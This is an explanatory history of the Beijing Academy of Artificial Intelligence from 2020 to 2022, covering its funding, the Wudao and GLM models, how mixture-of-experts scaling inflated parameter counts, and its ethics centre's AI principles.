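# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 2020 to 2022: the Wudao models and early work on AI ethics and risk

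## What the academy was and why it built large models

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research laboratory known in Chinese as Zhiyuan (智源). The city government set it up in November 2018 with the backing of the national Ministry of Science and Technology. It drew attention abroad in 2021, when it released Wudao (悟道), a family of AI models that it presented as the largest in the world. It also housed a centre for AI ethics and held a yearly conference. At the June 2026 conference, BAAI, now under president Wang Zhongyuan, released new models and four AI agents, including one for reading heart scans (Zheng 2026, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*). BAAI spent much of the period from 2020 to 2022 responding to a single American model, GPT-3.

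### A city's laboratory

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. The science minister and the city's mayor attended, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (Deng, 2018). BAAI was the third institute of its type in the city, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. Beijing issued an action plan for its AI industry on the same day. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) described the plan as guided by the science ministry and the municipal government.

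Most of what is known about BAAI's early funding comes from a report published around April 2019 on the news site Huanqiu. Beijing's science commission gave BAAI 340 million yuan, about 50 million US dollars at the time, for 2018 and 2019 combined. Haidian, the district where the big universities are, provided office space and helped with recruitment. The founding members included Peking University, Tsinghua University and the technology companies Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, also supplied researchers.

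The Chinese government usually pays for research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. BAAI's first big programme, the Zhiyuan Scholars, instead gave selected scientists a lump sum and let them decide on the technical route, the staff and the spending. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's president, described the aim as finding the best people and giving them money they could use freely. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported that BAAI had chosen 69 scholars by the end of October 2019. BAAI also had joint laboratories with companies, in which the partner institution that did the work kept the intellectual property. The first, with the computer-vision company Megvii, released a collection of more than 600,000 images in which annotators had marked about 10 million objects.

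The academy first spread its money over dozens of professors who chose their own questions, and the research directions that Huang named in October 2019 (mathematical foundations, machine learning, language understanding, information retrieval and chips) did not include large models. It concentrated its effort later, with Wudao. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, call this approach "big science", in which a state-sponsored laboratory pools people and money from government, universities and industry, and often builds the model itself. They found the same pattern at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, and thought it might suit large models better than ordinary grants do, because the computing costs so much.

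By June 2021 BAAI had about a hundred researchers "in various levels of seniority and residency", according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion parameters* (Du, 2021). Many of them came from the universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the headcount is a poor guide to how many people worked only at BAAI. In late 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government credited BAAI with having "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in three years, a total that presumably includes work scholars did in their own departments.

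Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman, had led the project that BAAI grew out of. Zhang had co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, then served as chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and by 2021 was also a partner at a venture capital firm. In public, Zhang made the broad economic case for BAAI's work. Huang Tiejun was the institute's president from the start while heading the computer science department at Peking University, and introduced its scholar programme and wider research plan. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, was academic vice-president and led Wudao. Tang had earlier worked on data mining and knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the links between them. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* lists AMiner, a database of researchers that went online in 2006, and XLORE, a graph that links Chinese and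 English knowledge, as part of that earlier work. Tang and colleagues also started a company, Zhipu.AI, to develop uses for the models.

### Parameters, pre-training and GPT-3

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the numbers in this calculation, which are called parameters. They start out more or less random, so the first guesses are useless. A program measures how far each guess is from the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more examples until the guesses are good.

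For most of the 2010s, engineers built a new model for each job. Huang explained the drawbacks in an October 2021 article in Science and Technology Daily, *同一模型完成多场景任务 人工智能大模型或加速技术落地*. A small model needed hand-labelled data and was less accurate when that data ran short. It rarely worked outside its original setting, and it needed a lot of manual tuning by specialists who were scarce and expensive.

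In pre-training, engineers first train one network on a very large body of unlabelled material, for instance by hiding words in ordinary text and having the network predict them. The material needs no labels because the text already contains the answers. Engineers can then use the network as it is or adapt it to a particular task with a small number of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A large model (大模型; BAAI's English papers say "big model") is a network pre-trained on broad data that can serve many tasks. The newspaper compared pre-training to a general undergraduate education and fine-tuning to graduate school. It also described the shift with a pun, from 大炼模型, roughly "smelting models en masse", to 炼大模型, "smelting big models". The pun would probably have reminded Chinese readers of the backyard steel furnaces of the late 1950s.

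The approach became famous in May 2020, when OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Slides by Tang on a Tsinghua University site trace the growth from 110 million parameters in the first GPT in 2018 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 in 2019, and then to GPT-3. GPT-3 was about 1,600 times as large as the first GPT, released two years earlier. Researchers had also found that a model's performance improves predictably as it grows, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws. As Ding and Xiao note, the number of parameters could therefore serve as a rough proxy for quality. The race for size slowed only in 2022, after a DeepMind model called Chinchilla showed that more training data might matter as much as more parameters.

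In an interview with Smith (2022) for the podcast Eye on AI, *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, Tang dated the idea of training on "all the data in the world" to 2018, before GPT-3, and the official start of Wudao to September or October 2020, four or five months after GPT-3 came out. Tang's plan had three stages. The team would first follow GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, then build something comparable, and finally, it hoped, build the best. So even if the ambition was older, GPT-3 seems to have determined when the work began and what would count as success. In the press, *China's GPT-3?* (Hecate He, 2021) likewise presented the first Wudao release, in March 2021, as a bid to give China its own large pre-trained models.

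### The case for scale

Zhang had two independent arguments for building large models. One was about the direction of AI research. At the June 2021 conference, Zhang said that large models combined with large computing power were a route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the range of problems people can. Reports differ on how strong this claim was. In Du's account, Zhang called big models and big computing "the way" to general intelligence. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (Hua, 2021), a Chinese report from the same day, gives the phrase as "one feasible path" (一条可行路径), which leaves room for others.

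The other argument was economic. Zhang compared a large model to a power plant. Data is the fuel, the model converts it into a general capacity for intelligent work, and applications draw on that capacity as appliances draw current. With enough connections, the result would be a grid, for which Zhang coined the word 智网, or "intelligence network". Huang said a small company could then call on a shared model directly instead of hiring its own algorithm specialists. Huang also expected only the few biggest and best models to end up in commercial use. If so, a laboratory with a middling model would have very little, which is a strong reason to build a very large one at once. This argument could hold even if large models never led to general intelligence.

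Unlike a badly run power plant, which still produces ordinary electricity, a flawed shared model passes its flaws into everything that developers build on it. Researchers at Stanford had made this point in August 2021, and the people at BAAI knew about the problem. Huang said the whole field faced it, and proposed cleaner training data and more basic research into how the models work.

Huang also told the 2021 conference that large models alone would not produce general intelligence. BAAI had set up separate laboratories for physics and the life sciences. Wudao was to be its model for information, Tiandao (天道) its model for physics and Tianyan (天演) its model for life, and BAAI meant to fuse all three in the very distant future. The plan suggests that the president and the chairman favored somewhat different approaches, or at least stressed different ones. Tang's position lay in between. Tang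 told Science and Technology Daily that growth was inevitable because larger models can hold more information. But Tang, who had spent fifteen years building knowledge graphs, also wanted to join the models to such graphs and to logical reasoning.

### The case for a Chinese model

Besides these general arguments for large models, language was part of the reason for BAAI to build its own when OpenAI already had one. In the slides, Tang described an urgent need for a very large pre-trained model centred on Chinese. As far as Tang knew, GPT-3 had only English.

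BAAI also built large models out of concern about access. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers send it requests through an interface, or API, which it did not offer in China. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert, whom they do not name, from an official BAAI video of 2021. The expert warned that if language models became an important strategic resource, such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade". The expert also likened the development of large models to an arms race and said BAAI had a "duty" to release its own.

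Ding and Xiao classify this argument as technonationalism, but the restriction was real and had everyday effects. When asked how Wudao compared with GPT-3, Tang told Smith that the team had never run the test because it could not get the API. A home-grown model would not, however, end the dependence on American chips. Of the 26 Chinese models that Ding and Xiao studied, only three came with an explicit statement that their makers had trained them without processors from Nvidia, the American chip company. Tang said that a break in cooperation with the United States would at the very least delay Chinese research "because we do not have powerful chips."

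Tang also didn't present the work as an arms race, saying that the models were open and the science was for the whole world. Both this attitude and the competitive one evidently existed inside BAAI, and it would be a mistake to treat either as the institute's official reason for building large models.

### "The OpenAI of China"

BAAI's leaders encouraged comparisons with OpenAI. Du joked that they could not talk for five minutes at the 2021 conference without mentioning it. The two organizations had much in common, including the stated goal of general intelligence, a board of directors, and a recognition that a very big number helps with hiring and business.

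BAAI differed from OpenAI most clearly in its funding, much of which came from the science ministry and the city of Beijing rather than private funders. State ties also helped in other ways. Some of Wudao's core members had worked on China's national supercomputers, which helped the team get time on them, and local governments were ready users of BAAI's results. Huang later described the institute's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" (Peking University, *Huang Tiejun*, 2025).

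The two laboratories also distributed their models differently. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gave users access through an API. BAAI published much of its code and released its smaller models openly. Partner companies collected the largest models on hard disks because, Tang explained, hosting them for the public was too expensive. The difference was partly one of timing, since BAAI planned to launch a platform of APIs with commercial potential in 2022.

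State money comes with expectations, though. Smith asked Tang how researchers could stay out of a rivalry between governments and their armed forces. Tang hoped to do science "for the world, not just one country", but said there was also national research, "which means we should do something on demand". Tang thought this was probably the same everywhere.

In March 2025 the US government added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. In the rule (Federal Register, 2025), the government accused BAAI and a Beijing company of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis" and asked the US government to withdraw it (Associated Press, *US adds Chinese tech firms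 to its export control list*, ABC News).

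## How the Wudao models were built and what 1.75 trillion parameters meant

Wudao was a set of separate models that shared a name. BAAI announced the first model, Wenhui, on 11 January 2021, released four together as Wudao 1.0 in March, and presented Wudao 2.0 at its conference on 1 June. Some reference pages wrongly date the second release to 2022. The 1.75 trillion parameters that made Wudao famous belonged to a single model in the second release, and its developers published very little about that model.

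### The models

Wenyuan, also called CPM, was a line of language models that began with Chinese. Wenlan handled images and text together, and its team trained the first version on 50 million captioned pictures. Wensu was for biology. Its developers based it on the design of BERT, a Google language model, and trained it on a 100-gigabyte database of proteins, then on genetic data from human immune cells and drug-resistant bacteria.

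GLM (General Language Model), which mattered most in the long run, came out of Wenhui. BERT learns by filling gaps using the words on both sides, which makes it good at classifying and understanding text. GPT models learn by predicting the next word, which makes them good at writing. GLM learns by filling in a blanked-out stretch of text one word at a time, using the text on both sides. In the interview *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, Tang argued that one model could then do both jobs.

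CogView, which generates pictures from Chinese captions, followed in May 2021. It turns an image into a string of tokens, the small units that a language model processes, and treats the caption and picture as one sequence. To choose among candidate pictures, it measures how well the caption can be predicted from each one. CogView beat the first DALL-E on a standard test that used blurred photographs. The second release also included M6, a model for images and text that Tsinghua had built with Alibaba.

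Ding and Xiao collected dates, sizes and rough estimates of training compute for most of the Wudao family. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP.

| Model | Task | Parameters | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenyuan 1.0 (CPM) | Chinese text | 2.6 billion | December 2020 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Wenlan 1.0 | Images and text | 1 billion | March 2021 | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
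| Wenhui 1.0 (GLM) | Text | 11.3 billion | March 2021 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| CogView | Text to image | 4 billion | May 2021 | 2.68 × 10²² |
| Wenyuan 2.0 (CPM-2) | Chinese and English text | 11 billion; 198 billion in a second version | June 2021 | No figure |
| Wenlan 2.0 | Images and text | 5.3 billion | October 2021 | 9.0 × 10²¹ |

Most of these models are far smaller than GPT-3. The two very large parameter counts in Wudao 2.0, 198 billion and 1.75 trillion, come from a design that adds parameters with little extra computation.

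### How a mixture of experts works

GPT-3 is a dense model: it uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused on any one token. Google researchers published the modern form of this design in 2017, and by early 2021 Google had reached 1.6 trillion parameters with Switch Transformer. Google's software depended on its own chips, so *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) presented an open version for ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and PyTorch, the programming tool that most AI researchers use.

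The design changes one part of the network. In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same sub-network, called the feed-forward network. A mixture of experts has many of these side by side, the "experts", plus a very small extra network called the gate. When a token x arrives, the gate gives every expert a score. The program keeps the k experts with the highest scores, usually one or two, and runs the token through those alone. It then multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's score and adds up the results. If the gate has picked experts 1 and 3, with scores s₁ and s₃, the output is

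y = s₁E₁(x) + s₃E₃(x)

where E₁(x) is what expert 1 makes of the token. The multiplication is there for the sake of training. Since the scores affect the output, training can adjust the gate along with everything else.

In the speed tests by He and colleagues, each expert had two layers of 1,024 × 4,096 parameters, about 8.4 million in total. Ninety-six experts would store about 805 million parameters, but a token sent to two experts would use only about 17 million of them, roughly 2%. With 960 experts, the stored total would be ten times as large, but the work per token would be almost the same.

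All those idle parameters still need memory, so FastMoE spreads the experts over many GPUs. A token on one GPU may then need an expert on another. Before sending any tokens, the GPUs count how many each has for each expert, exchange the counts and set aside memory accordingly. Each expert processes its tokens as one batch, and the program puts the results back in their original order. Batching matters because a GPU that handles tokens one at a time reaches less than 5% of its peak speed. *China's GPT-3?* reported that FastMoE was 47 times as fast as "the traditional PyTorch implementation". Jiaao He, the lead developer, clarified in Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) that the 47-fold gain was over processing tokens one by one.

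He and colleagues also tested whether the extra parameters helped. They trained two versions of a 12-layer GPT model on eight GPUs for 70 hours each, one dense and one with 96 experts in each layer. They halved the inner width of the experts, so that two of them did about as much arithmetic as the single network they replaced. The dense model trained about three times as fast, because a mixture of experts needs so much communication, but the mixture of experts had the lower error after 70 hours. This is decent evidence that the design works, though the test was far below the scale of a trillion parameters.

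A known weakness of this design is that the gate can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others with little training. Google's systems had methods for balancing the load, but FastMoE lacked them when the paper came out in March 2021. Hua reported on 1 June that FastMoE supported Google's methods, but six weeks later Tang told Zeta Alpha that the work to add them was still in progress. If Tang's answer was up to date, some of the 1.75 trillion parameters may have had very little training.

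### CPM-2, the documented case

*CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) properly describes one large mixture of experts in Wudao 2.0, the second Wenyuan model. Its developers built it in three stages, each starting from the result of the one before to save computation.

The researchers first trained the model on Chinese text only, hiding 15% of the tokens, in stretches of about ten, for it to predict. They then added English, at one part to two parts Chinese, a ratio that let the model learn English without losing its Chinese. This gave a dense model with 11 billion parameters. Finally, they copied the model several times to make the experts, which brought the total to 198 billion. The copies started out identical, and only further training made them differ. The gate used a fixed random rule that sent each token to just one expert and tended to send similar tokens to the same one.

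The 198-billion-parameter version has more parameters than GPT-3, but it uses at most about 11 billion of them on any one token, a sixteenth of what GPT-3 uses.

The training text came from WuDaoCorpora, which BAAI built for the project. It held 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of cleaned English text from encyclopedias, novels, question-and-answer sites, scientific literature, e-books, news and reviews. Ding and Xiao count such datasets among the lasting benefits of the Chinese work on large models, since other teams could train on them too.

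Zhang and colleagues compared CPM-2 with mT5, Google's family of multilingual models, after fine-tuning both on Chinese tasks. On the CUGE index, which sets the smallest mT5 model at 100, CPM-2 scored 198 and the 13-billion-parameter mT5-XXL scored 190. On Math23K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, CPM-2 got 69.4% right and mT5-XXL got 61.6%. Nearly all of CPM-2's lead on the index comes from arithmetic and translation, where the smallest mT5 did so badly that a moderate gain raises the index score a lot. On most of the other tests, CPM-2 and mT5-XXL were within about a point of each other. Later models surpassed these 2021 results long ago, but the results show that CPM-2 was competent and roughly level with Google's best multilingual model.

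All of these scores are for the dense model with 11 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the jump to 198 billion made it better. To deal with the practical problem of size, Zhang and colleagues wrote InfMoE, a program that lets a single GPU run a model too big for its memory by moving parts of the model in and out as needed.

### Testing the headline figure

BAAI presented the 1.75-trillion-parameter model as ten times the size of GPT-3 and as a new record, ahead of Switch Transformer. Both claims were true as parameter counts. The comparison with Switch Transformer was reasonable because both models were sparse mixtures of experts, whereas GPT-3 was dense.

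A year later, Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*, an account from the Knowledge Engineering Group that Tang leads, made the difference between the two clearer. According to this account, the developers had extended a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. If each expert is the same size as the part of the dense model it replaced, about 1.2 billion parameters were used for every token and about 3.6 billion existed in 480 versions, which gives the total of 1.75 trillion. A token that went to one expert used 4.8 billion parameters, and a token that went to two used about 8.4 billion. GPT-3 used between 20 and 36 times as many per token.

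Idle parameters can still improve a model. In *DeepSpeed-MoE*, Microsoft researchers Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 128 experts in every other layer, for a total of 52 billion parameters. It performed about as well as a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters, but took roughly as much computing to train as one with 1.3 billion. Its total parameter count was therefore about eight times that of a dense model of similar quality.

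This can be applied to Wudao in two ways, with very different results. If experts make a model as good as a dense one five times the size of its base, Wudao's 4.8-billion-parameter base would match a dense model of 24 billion parameters, about a seventh the size of GPT-3. Dividing Wudao's total parameter count by eight instead gives a dense equivalent of about 220 billion, somewhat more than GPT-3. The lower estimate is probably closer, since each added expert tends to help less, but both assume that the team trained the model thoroughly on good data.

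It is hard to establish whether it did. In April 2023, Ding and Xiao reported finding no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion model. Rajbhandari and colleagues had noted in January 2022 that FastMoE's developers had not yet published results from large-scale training. This lack of published results does not show that the training never took place. Partner companies took copies of the largest model, which suggests that it was at least usable.

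Ding and Xiao also objected that English-language reports described Wudao 2.0 as one system that could do everything from writing to protein folding, when it was a series of models with different skills. Tsinghua University was partly to blame, because it also introduced Wudao as a single AI that could understand and generate both text and images.

Comparisons with GPT-3 were also unreliable. In March 2021 *China's GPT-3?* credited the 2.6-billion-parameter Wenyuan model with GPT-3-like performance on 20 Chinese tasks, but the team had never run the comparison because it had no access to GPT-3. Even with access, the scores might not have been comparable, since the models' results depended heavily on how testers worded their prompts.

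Tang's interview gives the fullest account of the training. The team had cleaned more than 1.5 terabytes of Chinese text, 1.4 terabytes of English text and two terabytes of images. It trained the smaller models, up to about 100 billion parameters, on ordinary hardware and used a Sunway supercomputer, a Chinese machine with Chinese processors, for the largest. Tang also said that the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters in June 2021, but that it was "not convergent". The team had stopped long before the model finished learning, because it only wanted to prove that the machine could handle one of that size. This shows that the group was willing to call a model trained when it had only been run, but not how far it trained the model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

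In July 2021, a few weeks after the launch, Tang told Zeta Alpha that "it is not guaranteed" that using a mixture of experts to add parameters will make a model perform better. Jiaao He added that the general ability of such models was still unclear.

Training compute is a better basis for comparison than size because it counts the operations performed in training. GPT-3 took 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). The highest figure for any Wudao model in Ding and Xiao's list is CogView's 2.68 × 10²² FLOP, about a twelfth of GPT-3's total. They give no figure for the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. If it had been trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, it would have needed something like a twentieth to a thirty-sixth of GPT-3's compute. Yuan 1.0, which the Chinese server maker Inspur released in October 2021, had a seventh of Wudao's parameters but took slightly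 more compute than GPT-3.

By June 2021, BAAI had shown that a Chinese team could write the software to spread a model with 1.75 trillion parameters over a supercomputer and run it, which hardly anyone outside Google could do at the time. It had not shown that the model was better than GPT-3, and the evidence suggests it probably wasn't.

### Bigger still, then dense

In April 2022 researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang presented BaGuaLu, a system for training even larger mixture-of-experts models on the newest Sunway supercomputer. Ding and Xiao's table lists a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and an ability to train up to 174 trillion. They write in the text that the group trained a "brain-scale" model with 174 trillion parameters, but that figure is the system's capacity, and nobody had a finished model of that size.

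By then Tang's group had changed course. In December 2021 it met and decided to build GLM-130B, a dense model in Chinese and English that anyone could download. The developers said the alternative, mixtures of experts, "do not perform as well as dense models of the same scale." They chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size would just fit on a single server with eight A100s, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time.

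The group had trouble finding anyone to pay for the computing. Training a dense model of this size was also much harder than training one a tenth as large. Hardware failed at random, values inside the network grew out of control, and the software could not always resume after a crash. The developers spent the spring adapting their code to four kinds of processor, three of them Chinese. On 26 April 2022 Tang's company, Zhipu.AI, agreed to provide the machines. Training began on 6 May and by 3 July had covered 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese and half English.

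Ding and Xiao list 96 A100 processors for GLM-130B's training run and estimate its compute at 4.6 × 10²² operations. Tsinghua KEG, which developed the model, reports 96 servers with eight processors each, or 768 processors, and is surely right. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 130 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens would require about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. That is nearly seven times Ding and Xiao's estimate and almost exactly what GPT-3 took. So GLM-130B, with less than a tenth of the parameters of the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, was the first model from this circle that clearly matched GPT-3 in training compute.

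GLM-130B, which the group released in August 2022, also had public scores that could be compared with GPT-3's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 44.8%, about one point more than GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of an English passage, it scored 80.2% against GPT-3's 76.2%. The developers called these intermediate results. They thought the model was undertrained, and estimated from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla that it should have been trained on ten times as much text.

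Several of the people involved went on to lead commercial AI companies in China. Zhipu built its chatbot ChatGLM on the GLM line, and Tang's later slides on a Tsinghua University site include both GLM-130B and ChatGLM in a five-year plan that began in 2019. Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote the FastMoE paper while at the start-up Recurrent AI, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

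## The ethics centre and the annual conferences

BAAI released a set of ethical guidelines for AI, the Beijing AI Principles, in May 2019, more than a year before it began work on its Wudao large models. Zeng Yi led the drafting and ran BAAI's ethics centre. Zeng was also a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng's group worked on AI modelled on the brain.

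### A small centre with several names

The centre's English name varies between sources. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describing its work in 2019 and 2020 in *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, call it the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety. By September 2020 it was the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development, according to Foreign Policy News' *Artificial Intelligence for children*. A biography of Zeng at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also uses that name. The name probably changed during 2020, though an undated biography at GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation in Geneva, has the older one. TU Wien's *Yi Zeng* gives a third version, "Ethics and Governance", possibly through confusion with the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directed at the Institute of Automation.

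The two centres are hard to tell apart in practice. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications* lists BAAI's principles alongside the Institute of Automation's own work, and Zeng, Enmeng Lu, Kang Sun and Cunqing Huangfu recur as authors. These author lists are the best guide to who did the work. Zeng and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price also led a China-UK research centre that opened in November 2019, and Zeng wrote with Cambridge researchers about the barriers to cooperation between cultures on AI ethics.

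BAAI's centre drafted principles, ran surveys and dealt with ethicists abroad. No record shows that it had the power to approve a model, delay a release or set conditions for a partnership, or that it reviewed Wudao. The publications that Zeng's group lists for 2018 to 2022 include work on facial recognition, the pandemic and the metaverse, but no title mentions Wudao or language models. The group may have advised the model builders informally.

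### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI published the principles on 25 May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). TechNode, a news site about Chinese technology, named the three companies as individual endorsers, but Xinhua's wording suggests that the league signed for them.

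The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, available in full from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, has 15 points. Seven are about research and development. Under these, developers should respect privacy, dignity and autonomy, reduce bias, make systems easier to explain and audit, and share AI platforms so that no one monopolises them. Three are about use. Under one of these, on informed consent, people should be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. The last five are about governance. Here the *Principles* recommend caution with AI that could destroy many jobs, international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that change with the technology, and more detailed guidelines for each field.

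The fifteenth point, on long-term planning, is only two sentences long. The first encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence (human intelligence extended by machines), artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The second calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

Few public documents on AI ethics mentioned superintelligence in 2019, so the clause was unusual, especially for a state-backed laboratory. But the text doesn't describe the risks or specify who should study them, who should fund the research, or what to do if it found a serious danger. An earlier point is that AI systems should be controllable, but it doesn't distinguish a faulty product from a machine that people could no longer stop.

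### Where the long-term clause came from

Zeng had identified the gap five months earlier. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of principles from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. They chose ten topics, such as privacy, safety and fairness, and picked keywords for each by hand. To catch other wordings, they used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. They ranked other words by their similarity to each keyword and kept every word that ranked above the first one that clearly meant something else. They then searched all 27 texts for the words on the expanded lists.

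A text's coverage was the share of the ten topics it mentioned, and Zeng's own Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018 mentioned eight. Companies wrote a lot about collaboration but less about privacy and security, and governments mentioned accountability significantly less than academic and non-profit groups. Most of the 27 texts left out general intelligence and superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues recommended that future principles include long-term plans for both. The last of the Beijing principles follows that recommendation closely.

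The method is crude, as its developers partly admitted. The word "race" could mean an arms race or racial bias. A topic counted as covered if one of its words appeared even once, so two sentences on superintelligence would count the same as a detailed plan. The comparison is useful for finding what a text omits, but it is a poor measure of how seriously its writers took a subject.

Zeng kept adding to the collection, which had grown to 76 sets of principles by the end of October 2020. None covered more than 70% of the topics on a more detailed list. Zeng concluded that principles from different countries should complement one another rather than compete.

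The Beijing principles are easy to confuse with the eight Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a national expert committee issued about three weeks later, on 17 June 2019. Zeng sat on that committee and was a main author of both documents, but only the Governance Principles came from a national body. The committee also issued a set of ethical norms in 2021, which Zeng helped write.

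### Principles without enforcement

In 2019, TechNode wrote that the Beijing principles had more substance than those published a few days earlier by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and credited them with acknowledging the risks of general intelligence and superintelligence. But it objected that they came with no concrete steps for carrying them out and lacked the central government's full authority, since the government had not written them. It also found them hard to take seriously while the Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance, including research on systems that could identify people's ethnicity. Chris Byrd, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in the same article that the world had enough AI principles and needed to get into the details.

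Zeng responded by writing more specific principles. On 14 September 2020, at the launch of a set for children, Zeng argued that much work remained on how general principles should apply to particular fields and groups. Children were using more online courses and games, and were less able than adults to judge the risks.

*Artificial Intelligence for Children*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, sets out 19 points that draw partly on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. Some are much more specific than the 2019 principles. Developers should hold products for children to higher standards of reliability and safety, because children behave unpredictably and nobody yet knows how AI affects their development. Developers should also tell children when they are dealing with a machine and explain how it works in terms suited to their age. Guardians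 should be able to refuse data collection or have the data erased. The document also calls for laws and review bodies that would "severely punish" anyone who used AI to violate children's rights.

So they did want enforcement, but by the state. The endorsers included Xiaomi, Megvii and the education company TAL, all of which had a commercial interest in the subject. A working group was to collect good and bad examples, promote the protection of children among companies, supply material to policymakers and share its experience abroad, but its tasks did not include checking whether the companies that had signed kept their commitments.

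In 2021 Zeng, Sun and Lu published a declaration on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it. Kaushik (2022), in *Declaration on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces and augment intelligence*, summarised its 12 recommendations. Doctors already use implants to treat Parkinson's disease and severe depression, at the risk of infection, seizures and bleeding in the brain. Zeng and colleagues were also concerned about healthy people using such devices to think better, which would give the rich an advantage at school and work if no one else could afford them. Devices that could read thoughts would make it impossible to keep those thoughts private.

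The declaration recommends that an interface should not replace human judgement until someone has proved that it can keep risks below the human level. Such proof would remove this objection, although the declaration also calls for respect for human autonomy in general. Another recommendation would forbid users to blame the device for things they were responsible for themselves.

These later texts partly addressed the complaint about vagueness but did much less about enforcement, which a research centre could not have provided.

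### Harmony between people and machines

Zeng gave the fullest account of the thinking behind this work in a November 2020 talk to the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* described three ways of seeing AI: as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy. Zeng preferred to see AI as a partner and associated the competitor or enemy view with most Western countries. Zeng argued that the aim should be "optimizing symbiosis", a phrase that also appears in the Beijing principles. Zeng traced this idea to the Confucian idea of harmony (和), in which different parties live together without becoming the same, and compared it with the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu.

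Zeng imagined a distant future in which people add machine parts and abilities to themselves, machines become more like people, and both may end up as what he called "super intelligent conscious living becomings". This probably explains why the long-term clause puts augmented intelligence next to general intelligence and superintelligence, since a plan that covers only artificial minds is incomplete if human and artificial minds are going to converge.

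In 2017 the engineering association IEEE recommended that AI remain subordinate to human judgement and control for the foreseeable future. Zeng and colleagues quoted this recommendation in their comparison and argued instead for principles that treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". But the Beijing principles, which Zeng drafted a few months later and which had to satisfy many institutions, say that AI "should serve humanity". Presumably Zeng saw service as right for present machines and partnership as right for later ones, but neither text explains when service should give way to partnership.

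Zeng did not think existing machines were ready to be partners. "We do not have machines that understand", Zeng told the council, and gave food delivery as an example. The software that planned riders' routes inferred from one rider's fast trip that others could do the same, without understanding what speeding meant for them. Riders who fell behind lost money, and some could keep up only by breaking traffic rules and risking their lives.

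Zeng had Meituan and its rival Ele.me in mind. Meituan was a founding member of BAAI, and by 2022 it was using a model from a partnership with the Wudao project that raised its search advertising revenue by 2.7%, according to Synced's *200+ World-Class AI Experts at BAAI 2022* (2022). Zeng could evidently criticise a member company in front of a foreign audience, but there is no sign that this gave the ethics centre any say in the partnership.

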